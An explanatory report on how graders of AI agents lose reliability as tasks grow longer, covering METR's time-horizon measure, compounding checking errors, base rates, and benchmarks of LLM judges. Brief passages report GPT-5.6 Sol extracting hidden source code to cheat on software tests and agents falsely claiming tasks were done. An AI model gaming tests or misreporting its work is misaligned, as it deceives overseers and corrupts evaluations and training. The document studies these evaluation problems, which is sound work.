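# How long tasks and late outcomes affect the grading of AI agents

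## Graders, episodes and the three meanings of a long horizon

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. It acts, reads the result and acts again until it declares the work finished or runs out of budget. Agents now take on jobs that would take a person hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 46% in October, up from 23% in March, on research tasks of two to four hours inside the company. The accuracy of such a figure depends on the grader, meaning whatever decided which attempts had succeeded. It is hard to tell whether graders get worse as the work gets longer, partly because "longer" can mean several things.

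An episode is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to grading. A trajectory is the full record of an episode, including every action, tool output, screenshot and message. Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript" in its engineering guide to agent evaluations. According to the guide, a task can have several graders, and evaluators run each task several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

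The cheapest grader is a test script, which runs fixed checks on what the agent left behind, such as whether the program compiles or the table contains the new row. It covers only what its author thought to check. A language model used as a grader is called a judge. A direct judge gets the record in one prompt, while an agentic judge looks through it with tools. Anthropic demonstrates the agentic kind on a one-page brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The judge fetches every web page the brief cites, searches it for the quoted words, checks that the quotation supports the claim, and scores the brief's coverage against a seven-item checklist. The third kind of grader is a person. People are slow and expensive, but evaluators usually treat their verdicts as the standard for the other two.

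Many evaluations combine grading by programs, language models and people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, has an agent attempt each task in its suite six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks have success criteria that a program can check. Language models, keyword searches and manual checks then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several human reviewers settle the final scores.

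It also matters what the grader checks, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. According to Tessl's summary, *Anthropic Evaluations*, Anthropic therefore uses "outcome" only for the final state of the environment, as opposed to what the agent said about it. That rule is sensible, but it leaves out anything that happens after the episode ends. A booking for the wrong month still leaves a reservation in the final state, and the traveller may not notice the mistake until they reach the airport.

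Developers use grades both to compare models and to train them. A developer can have a model attempt a task many times, keep the trajectories that passed and train the next model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward, and training shifts the policy (the model's way of choosing actions) towards whatever earned high grades. A wrong grade makes a comparison less accurate, and in training it can give the model a bad example to imitate or reward it for a mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls programming and mathematics natural targets for reinforcement learning because a machine can easily verify the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow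 to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

### Two ways to be wrong

A grader can pass work that failed (a false accept) or fail work that succeeded (a false reject). Anthropic's guide mentions a false reject in which a model "failed" an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. Suppose a grader has judged 100 episodes and someone later established whether each one had succeeded.

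| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that succeeded | 76 | 4 (false rejects) | 80 |
| Work that failed | 12 (false accepts) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The grader is right in 76 + 8 = 84 of 100 cases, so its plain accuracy is 84%, only four points more than a grader would score by passing everything unread. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on good work and the accuracy on bad work, removes the advantage of passing everything. The grader recognises 76 of 80 successes (95%) but only 8 of 20 failures (40%), so its balanced accuracy is 67.5%. A grader that always says "pass" gets 100% on the good work and 0% on the bad, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

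Anyone who plans to rely on the passed work needs a different number, the precision of a pass, which is the share of passed episodes that truly succeeded. In the table it is 76 out of 88, or about 86%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-accept rate, which is the share of all failed episodes that the grader passes. This grader passes 60% of failures, but they make up only 14% of its passes because few attempts failed. In a batch where most attempts failed, the same grader's precision would be far lower.

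The table assumes that someone knows the truth about each episode, but learning it can take seconds or months, depending on the task.

### Run length, task time and outcome delay

People use "long-horizon" to refer to three largely unrelated measures. Run length is the number of steps or tokens in the trajectory. Task time is how long a skilled person would need to do the task. Outcome delay is the time between the end of the episode and the result that matters. All three differ from the time the agent spends running.

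Suppose an agent copies a hundred addresses from a spreadsheet into a web form with no import button. At three clicks per address and two seconds per click, it finishes in ten minutes and leaves a trajectory of 300 clicks, perhaps with a screenshot for each, which is a lot for a judge to read. But the task time is short. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could work on them in parallel. By the same rule, the address job is a task of about half a minute done a hundred times. The outcome delay is close to zero because anyone can compare the form entries with the spreadsheet immediately.

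A proof may take a mathematician days to find, but if the final version is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step in seconds. The grader doesn't need the trajectory, so abandoned attempts don't affect the verdict. If the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, nothing that happens later can overturn that verdict.

Suppose an agent has to silence a recurring error message on a web server, and does so by switching off the scheduled job that produces it. The change is one line and would have taken a person a couple of minutes. But the job also renewed the site's security certificate, so a month later the certificate expires and browsers start blocking visitors. The run and the task time were both short, but grading took place before the certificate expired, when the site still worked and the error message was gone.

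Each of these lengths causes a different problem for a grader. A long trajectory may contain more than a judge can read carefully. A long task time makes it expensive to have a person redo the work for comparison. When the outcome is late, the decisive evidence does not exist yet when the judge grades the work. A careful judge might predict the expired certificate from the one-line change, but no judge could observe it that day. A larger context window, which lets a model read more text at once, helps with long trajectories but does not make late evidence available any sooner.

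### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of long tasks is based on task time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) as the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time.

To obtain it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For the remaining tasks it relies on expert estimates or on times from its own quality tests.) It then runs the agent and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

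$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The same curve yields an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, METR's chart shows about 4 hours at 80%, as Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it, against at least 16 hours at 50%.

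A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. METR says this does not mean the agent works alone for 16 hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers, and someone who already knew the codebase would usually need less time. METR therefore suggests reading "two hours" as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

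The horizon has grown quickly. In January, METR (2026) estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it calls its measurements in that range unreliable because only five of the 228 tasks are that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). Growth from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is a factor of about 274, or eight doublings in roughly three years, which is one every four and a half months. The 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace may have increased in 2024.

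On 3 March 2026, METR corrected part of this series for a mistake in the regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. METR's note of that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, reports that the correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-4 figure predates the correction and the Mythos figure follows it, but a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, which makes little difference over eight doublings.

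Other choices affect the estimates more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of GPT-4's successors were therefore improving in a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

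What graders count as success can change the figure even more, in one case by a factor of 24. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR treated such runs, and that METR endorsed neither figure.

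In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. People had to make that judgment, whereas a script could grade most of the older tasks.

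The older suite is therefore a limited guide to grading. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring. METR chose tasks that a program could score immediately, so the outcome delay stayed near zero while the task time that models could handle rose more than two-hundredfold. The trend shows that agents now finish work that would take a person a day or more, but not how well anyone would grade such work when a program can't score it.

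Naam estimates that in real use, agents inside OpenAI reach 80% success on research tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents inside Google on tasks of about nine minutes. Both figures are far below the 4 hours on METR's chart. The tasks and the ways of deciding success also differ, so the gap reflects more than the agents' abilities.

### A database migration

In a hypothetical case that has all three kinds of length, a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. The agent works for two days and takes about 3,000 steps to write a conversion script, copy the tables, repair errors and connect the company's software to the new server. An engineer might have needed two weeks. On the second evening, a test script confirms that every table has as many rows as before and that the software starts. A language-model judge reads the agent's closing summary and parts of the log,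 and the episode passes.

Six weeks later, a customer disputes a discount. The employee who opens the file finds that the note recording the discount stops mid-sentence. The new database allows only 255 characters in that column, and the conversion script cut every longer note to fit, without a warning. The company wiped the old server after a month, so the missing text can't be recovered from there.

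A check that compared the notes themselves would have exposed the loss on the first evening, but nobody had written one, and the row counts matched. Anyone who tabulated 100 episodes that week would have wrongly counted this one among the 76 correct passes, which would have raised the grader's measured accuracy.

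## How length turns small checking errors into wrong verdicts

The test script in the migration example checked only the row counts and whether the software started. Suppose the company had instead written a list of fifty requirements, including that every table is present, every note is complete, every date is in the right format, and the same people can log in. A grader who carefully checks all fifty can still reach the wrong verdict, and the risk depends on the length of the list.

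### Fifty requirements

Let *n* be the number of requirements and *e* the probability that the grader gets any one of them wrong, either by passing a requirement that the work violates or by failing one that it meets. If the errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ checks right}) = (1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.02, the grader gets every check right 90% of the time on a task with five requirements and 36% of the time on a task with fifty. With 35 or more requirements, the grader is more likely than not to make at least one mistake. To reach 90% with fifty requirements, it would have to cut its error rate tenfold, to 0.2% per check.

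A wrong check does not always produce a wrong verdict, though. Suppose the grader passes the migration only if all fifty checks pass. If the migration is flawless, any wrong check causes a false reject, which happens 64% of the time. If the migration violates exactly one requirement, the grader falsely accepts it only by missing that violation and raising no false alarm on the other 49 requirements, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 0.7%. With five requirements, that probability would be 1.8%. Going from five requirements to fifty lowers this grader's balanced accuracy from about 94% to 68%, entirely because of false rejects.

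Occasionally the grader misses the real violation but fails the work because of a false alarm elsewhere, reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges on recordings of computer work, includes a separate measure that counts a rejection only if the judge also names the right kind of mistake.

A grader who misses some violations but never raises false alarms makes the opposite error, passing bad work. Say the grader misses 20% of violations, and the agent violates each requirement with probability 2%. A longer list gives the agent more chances to go wrong, so more of the work that reaches the grader is bad. Each requirement passes with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.984, so the precision of a pass (the probability that passed work meets all n requirements) is (0.98/0.984)ⁿ. That is 98% for five requirements and 82%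 for fifty, although the grader misses the same share of violations in both cases.

The weakest assumption behind (1 − *e*)ⁿ is that checking errors are independent. A grader who misunderstands the instruction will probably get several checks wrong at once. In the extreme case, a grader misreads 2% of episodes completely and makes no mistakes on the rest. Each check is still wrong 2% of the time, but all fifty are right in 98% of episodes. If errors tend to occur together, (1 − *e*)ⁿ underestimates the chance that every check is right. Some evaluators deliberately try to make errors more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave the judge one criterion at a time in its main runs, because a good overall impression can otherwise raise the marks on unrelated criteria (the halo effect).

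Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models on the same items and estimated that their verdicts carried about as much information as two independent verdicts. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independence predicts fewer than one. Stronger models' errors may be more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies on one standard test, compared with 0.07 between those of a leading model and an open-weight one.

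Taking a majority vote over repeated judge calls reduces wrong acceptances in some cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared a majority vote of nine judge calls with a single call to a randomly chosen judge. On competition mathematics problems, the majority vote accepted slightly more wrong answers than the single call (53% against 51%), because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single call.

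### Reading some of the steps

Few graders can check every step of a long trajectory. If a grader reads *k* of *L* steps at random, and a defect shows in only one step, the probability of reading that step is *k*/*L*. For a grader who reads 20 steps, that is 50% in a 40-step trajectory, 5% in a 400-step trajectory, and 0.7% in the 3,000-step migration. A grader who reads the right step still has to recognise the defect.

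Many defects show in more than one step. If *d* steps show it, the probability of reading at least one of them is roughly

$$P(\text{found}) \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)^{d}$$

If ten of 400 steps show the defect, a grader who reads 20 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them, compared with 5% if only one step shows it. If the defect shows in a fixed share of the steps, the length of the trajectory hardly matters. When one step in ten shows it, a random sample of 20 will include at least one such step about 88% of the time, even in a run of 10,000 steps.

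Both patterns occur in AgentHorizon. In one 115-step recording, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person at the computer drew a pentagon. The pentagon remained through the recolouring and into the finished image, so a judge could have caught the error at many points. In another recording, a project update went to an all-staff channel, which the instruction had not asked for. Everything else looked complete. Claude Opus 4.7 passed this recording, and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

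Errors in long tasks often spread. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, found that most failures involved errors that cascaded from earlier turns, or a loss of context or stored state. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, note that one failed trajectory can show several types of failure at once. This should make failures in long tasks easier to find than *k*/*L* suggests.

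But a step can inherit an error without looking wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an early database table that wrongly includes deleted records. Every later analysis that uses the table gives results that are too high, but each looks fine on its own. The agents in LongDS-Bench also took fewer steps per turn as the work went on (4.3 fewer on average by the late stages), apparently because they relied on what they had already built. The paper suggests this may make early errors harder to detect. So *d* should count only the steps where a reader could see the error, which may be far fewer than the steps it affects.

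Instead of reading at random, an agentic judge can search the record for the riskiest actions, such as deletions, payments and messages to other people. If it knows where to look, it may find a single bad step among thousands. Lù and colleagues' results suggest that many models don't search well enough to benefit reliably. On their harder recordings, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% with the whole record in one prompt to 80.9% with tools for looking through it, while Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The surrounding software also differed between the two setups, so the tools may not explain all of the change.

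Length can also mislead a judge directly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed success without having achieved it. Judges tended to take long, complicated sequences of calls as evidence of completion, even when none of the calls had changed anything. Having the judge read more would not correct this error, because it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has read.

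### The same grader on easy and hard tasks

Suppose none of this happens, and the grader recognises 90% of good work and 90% of bad work at every length. Its passes still become less reliable when agents succeed less often. If *a* is the accuracy on good work, *b* the accuracy on bad work and *s* the share of episodes that succeed, then

$$\text{precision of a pass} = \frac{a\,s}{a\,s + (1-b)(1-s)}$$

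Suppose a grader judges 90% of successful episodes and 90% of failed ones correctly. In an easy batch of 100 episodes, of which 80 succeeded, it passes 72 successes and 2 failures, so the precision of a pass is 72/74, or 97%. In a hard batch of 100, of which only 20 succeeded, it passes 18 successes and 8 failures, and precision falls to 69%. Rejections change in the opposite direction, from 69% correct in the easy batch to 97% in the hard one, but this doesn't help anyone who uses only the passes, for instance to pick training examples.

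A grader's accuracy on bad work matters most when success is rare. The table applies the formula to the 90% grader and to two judges from AgentHorizon, using the judges' measured accuracies on its harder recordings.

| Grader | Accuracy on good work | Accuracy on bad work | Precision if 80% succeed | Precision if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 97% | 64% |
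| Qwen 3.6 27B, one prompt | 93.8% | 61.5% | 91% | 38% |

Although the two real judges are only about three points apart in balanced accuracy, most of Qwen's passing verdicts on the hard batch would be wrong, while most of GPT-5.5's would be right. These figures may not apply to ordinary agent failures, because the bad examples in AgentHorizon are competent recordings of a slightly different task, and Lù and colleagues picked the harder ones by testing other models on them.

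When something is very rare, even a good checker's reports of it are mostly wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that flag invented references in papers. If 2% of references are invented, a rate described in the paper as realistic for a publication venue, only about 16% of the best independent tool's flags would be correct. Similarly, if 2% of episodes succeeded, 15.5% of the hypothetical 90% grader's passes would be correct.

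### How agent success falls with length

This matters for long tasks only if agents succeed at them less often. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested that in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

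The compounding formula also applies to the agent. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a roughly 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. The models in the experiment did worse than a constant *p* would imply. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped. Models that reason before they answer did not show this drop and completed many more steps. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the runner-up, completed 432.

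In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine older models follow a hidden chain, where the agent must inspect each node to learn the next. Seven always succeeded at two hops. At 16 hops, the best model succeeded 33% of the time and four models never succeeded. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate was 100% at four hops, 87% at eight and 13% at 16. Every reported rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per model at each length, so the individual numbers are rough. One small model even did better at 16 hops than at four.

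Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks that they extended step by step in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. In every setting, success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on websites and after more extensions on operating systems and databases.

These experiments set the length of the task in advance. The number of steps an agent happened to take is much weaker evidence of the effect of length. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek agent answering research questions succeeded in 88.7% of runs that ended within 20 actions and in 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100, but it warns against reading these figures causally. An agent that can't find the answer keeps looking, so failure also makes runs longer. In *Odysseys*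 (2026), a set of long web tasks, raising the limit from 100 steps to 200 increased the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%.

The 2025 METR paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the task time at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the task time at which they succeed 50% of the time. If longer tasks lowered a model's success rate from 80% to 50%, the share of the 90% grader's passes that are correct would fall from 97% to 90%.

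Beyond that range, the answer depends on the shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this hypothesis, doubling the task time squares the success rate. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 17% of eight-hour tasks, and the precision of a pass would fall to 64%. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that the risk of failure declines during a task, so that agents do better on very long tasks than his model predicted and worse on short ones.

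Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a curve of success against task time can't show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. Suppose an agent gets through each ten minutes of an easy task with probability 95% and each ten minutes of a hard one with probability 50%. If half the tasks are easy, it gets through the first ten minutes 72.5% of the time. Most of the attempts still running are then on easy tasks, so the success rate for the next ten minutes rises to 79%, even though the risk didn't fall within any task.

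Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure were constant within each task, two successful runs of a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. Zhao found that the two shorter successes were more likely for all five leading models in METR's first data release, which suggests that the risk rises during the task. In the later release, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. Difficulty for an AI model may also grow faster than human working time. The dispute affects how quickly passes lose precision on long tasks, but all sides agree that success falls as tasks get longer.

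The other assumption, that the grader's accuracy stays at 90%, is roughly right in at least one case. The judge in *AgentSynth* (2025) accepted 94% of finished computer tasks with harmless changes and only 12% of near-misses, and its agreement with people declined only mildly on harder tasks. But Iyengar found that judges' error rates varied with question difficulty, and that wrong programs were more likely to pass a fixed set of tests if a stronger model wrote them. The share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If 31% of failures passed, precision on the hard batch would fall from 69% to 42%. However, one judge of software repairs was more lenient on easy problems than on hard ones, which would weaken the base-rate effect.

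### Results that need no history

For some work, these calculations don't imply that long runs are harder to grade. A formal proof is the clearest case, because the program that verifies it checks only the finished proof, not the abandoned attempts. A longer proof takes more computing time to verify, but a wrong verdict is not noticeably more likely. Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one may be difficult, but the length of the run doesn't make it harder.

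In the experiments on agent success, grading stayed equally accurate as tasks got longer, even though the agents' success collapsed. Sinha and colleagues could still compare the model's total with the correct one after 2,100 additions, and Mittal's simulator could check the end of a 16-hop chain as exactly as the end of a two-hop chain. The base-rate problem also nearly vanishes when false accepts are rare enough. If a checker passes 90% of good work and only one failure in a thousand, 99.6% of the episodes it passes are real successes when 20% of all episodes succeed, and 95% are when only 2% succeed.

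A reproducible number is weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. Rerunning the agent's script shows only that the script produces the reported figure. In the example of the table with deleted records, a rerun would give the same inflated total. To catch the error, the grader needs the right answer from another source or a second analysis that starts from the raw data. A correct result also doesn't rule out side effects, such as the message to all staff. If the instruction includes "and change nothing else", someone has to examine what the agent did or compare the before and after states of everything it could have changed.

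So the risk depends on how much a grader must check, which is hard to judge from how long the work took. An agent can draft a fifty-clause contract in a minute, but a lawyer then has to read all fifty clauses. The hundred addresses took 300 clicks, but one automatic comparison with the spreadsheet shows whether they are right. In the migration, a program that compared every field in the old and new databases would have checked all the copying at once, whether the agent had taken 300 steps or 3,000. It would not show whether the agent had left a copy of the customer data on some other machine. To find that out, a grader would have to check every step, so a longer task would take more checking.

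## Judging from part of the record

Suppose a company asks an agent to update forty prices in a spreadsheet, export the list as a PDF, and email it to the company's twelve wholesale customers. The agent takes 240 steps. At step 190 it addresses the email to a group called "Customers", which also contains 300 retail customers, who pay more. It sends the email at step 200 and spends the last forty steps filing the PDF in a shared folder. In its closing message, the agent reports that the wholesale customers have the new prices.

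Even the full record lacks some of the facts a judge would need. The mail program displayed only the group's name, so none of the 240 screenshots shows who belongs to it. The address book would have shown the members, but the agent never opened it. The record also doesn't show whether the mail server delivered the message or how a retail customer reacted on learning that others pay less. A judge with the complete trajectory could at best become suspicious of the word "Customers", and most judges get only part of it.

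### What reaches the judge

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges that prepare the record of a web task in different ways. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, gets the agent's final answer and screenshots but no list of actions. It keeps only the last screenshots, up to a limit of 30 by default. For the price list, those would be from steps 211 to 240, when the agent was filing the PDF. The second judge, WebJudge, has a model rate how relevant each screenshot is to the task, and passes on the highest-rated ones with the full list of actions. If the model rates screenshots of the spreadsheet above one of an address line, the mistake may appear only in the list of actions.

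Rosset and colleagues built the third judge, the Universal Verifier, which first writes a list of success criteria. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the best few for each. This takes 1,920 ratings for 240 screenshots and eight criteria, but it gives a criterion such as "only wholesale customers receive the list" its own screenshots. A separate pass checks for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong.

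On 106 web runs graded by outside annotators, the WebVoyager judge passed 60% of the failed runs, WebJudge 40% and the Universal Verifier 8%. Part of the gap came from the judges running on different models, and when all three used GPT-5.2, the figures were 28%, 26% and 8%. The Universal Verifier also failed 31% of the successful runs, compared with 18% for the WebVoyager judge on the same model. On another 140 runs, it passed only 1% of the failed runs, but Rosset and colleagues had used those runs to develop it. They attribute about half of its improvement during development to better criteria, so the choice of screenshots can't explain its whole advantage.

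Evaluators also often shrink screenshots before giving them to the judge. In the AgentHorizon benchmark, Lù and colleagues reduced each one to 512 by 332 pixels for judges that get the whole record in one prompt. A full-HD screen has about twelve times as many pixels, so small text such as the name of an address group may become unreadable. For models that can't accept enough images, the researchers also merged four consecutive screenshots into one picture.

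Other judges read a condensed version of the run instead. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested several such formats on 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, with experts labelling every run. Many of the judges got the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a structured text description of the page). Llama 3.3's precision was 67.7% with the final tree and 52.5% when a model first summarised every change from one page to the next, though the prompts and the scoring also differed. Adding information didn't always help. GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% with both the screenshot and the tree.

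GPT-4o had the highest precision of the twelve judges, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Some errors occurred because judges trusted the agent's own account. One agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so these figures can't be compared directly with the balanced accuracies in AgentHorizon, which the same lead author published a year and a half later. GPT-4o recognised 83.1% of the successes. If 30% of all runs had succeeded, its balanced accuracy would have been about 84%.

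### AgentHorizon

The recordings in AgentHorizon show people, not agents, carrying out tasks. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves following each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. After review, Lù and colleagues had 1,373 items, with 523 successes and 850 failures. The median item has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Most involve two desktop applications.

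A judge can't spot these failures by looking for unfinished work, because the person in the recording finished something. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instruction from Qwen 3.6 27B, it passed about 99% of both the successes and the failures.

To separate hard items from easier ones, Lù and colleagues had three open-weight models judge each item eight times. An item went into the hard split if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. That gave 528 hard items and 683 easier ones, and they set aside another 162 for development.

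They then tested eight models as both direct and agentic judges. The direct judges got up to 300 steps in one prompt, while the agentic judges started with a text file containing the instruction and the list of actions, and chose which screenshots to open. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the eight models, and how many images each opened per recording as an agentic judge.

| Judge | Hard split, one prompt | Hard split, with tools | Easier split, one prompt | Easier split, with tools | Images opened |
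|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 92.6% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 93.6% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge on the hard split. Tools raised the hard-split scores of four of the eight models and lowered the scores of the other four. On the easier split, only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B did better with tools. Claude Opus 4.7, which Lù and colleagues tested only with tools, scored 76.0% on the hard split and 94.6% on the easier one.

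One likely reason for the losses is that some models opened few images. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 per recording, or one for every ten steps of a median recording. Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum the prompt asked for, and did worse than a coin toss on the hard split. Opening more images isn't enough by itself, since Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 and gained almost nothing.

Scores can also depend heavily on the software that comes with the tools. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6%, 70.4% and 51.2% on the hard split in three different agent programs, all below the 77.6% it reached without tools. The comparison may also exaggerate Qwen's loss, because Lù and colleagues chose the hard items with open-weight models working as agentic judges, so the hard split collects recordings on which such judges fail. On the easier split, the loss was only 2.4 points.

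The end of these recordings reveals little to the judge. Lù and colleagues tested this with an ablation, removing parts of the input to see what the judge relies on. Given only the instruction and the final screenshot, the judge passed 41% of the successes and 43% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. Given the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, its balanced accuracy was 57.7%. These runs covered 524 items, apparently with Qwen 3.6 27B as the judge. Lù and colleagues give no score for the complete input on the same items, so the exact loss in accuracy is unknown.

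The final screen can be more useful in other settings. *ANCHOR* (2026) generates training examples for computer-using agents and filters them with a model that checks the final screen. People independently judged 100 of the runs and agreed with the model on 87. Part of the difference may be that a swapped instruction in AgentHorizon always leaves competent, finished work on the screen, while an agent that gets stuck often leaves visible signs of it. The 87% is also not corrected for chance agreement, which can be high when most of the sampled runs are good.

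### Naming a harmful side effect

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges what kind of failure they had found. A critical mistake misses the main goal. A misunderstanding gets a detail wrong without harming anyone outside the task. A bad side effect is something costly, risky or embarrassing that happens even though the goal is reached. In one 195-step recording, for example, the person also published a changelog that the instruction hadn't mentioned, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the recording.

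GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 78% of the critical mistakes and 73% of the misunderstandings, but only 24.1% of the bad side effects. No other agentic judge identified more than 12.1% of the side effects.

GPT-5.5 missed three-quarters of the harmful recordings, but these misses include recordings that it rejected with the wrong label. The hard split has 301 failures, 107 of them bad side effects, and GPT-5.5 with tools rejected 271 of the 301. Even if all 30 failures that it passed were side effects, it still rejected 77 of the 107, or 72%. So in many cases it rejected the recording but gave the wrong reason.

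A judge may find it hard to choose the right label from a recording. A misunderstanding becomes a bad side effect when it causes trouble for someone else, and screenshots of one person's computer rarely show that trouble. In the price-list example, a judge might notice the wrong address group and call it a mistake in following the instruction, unaware that 300 retail customers now know the wholesale prices.

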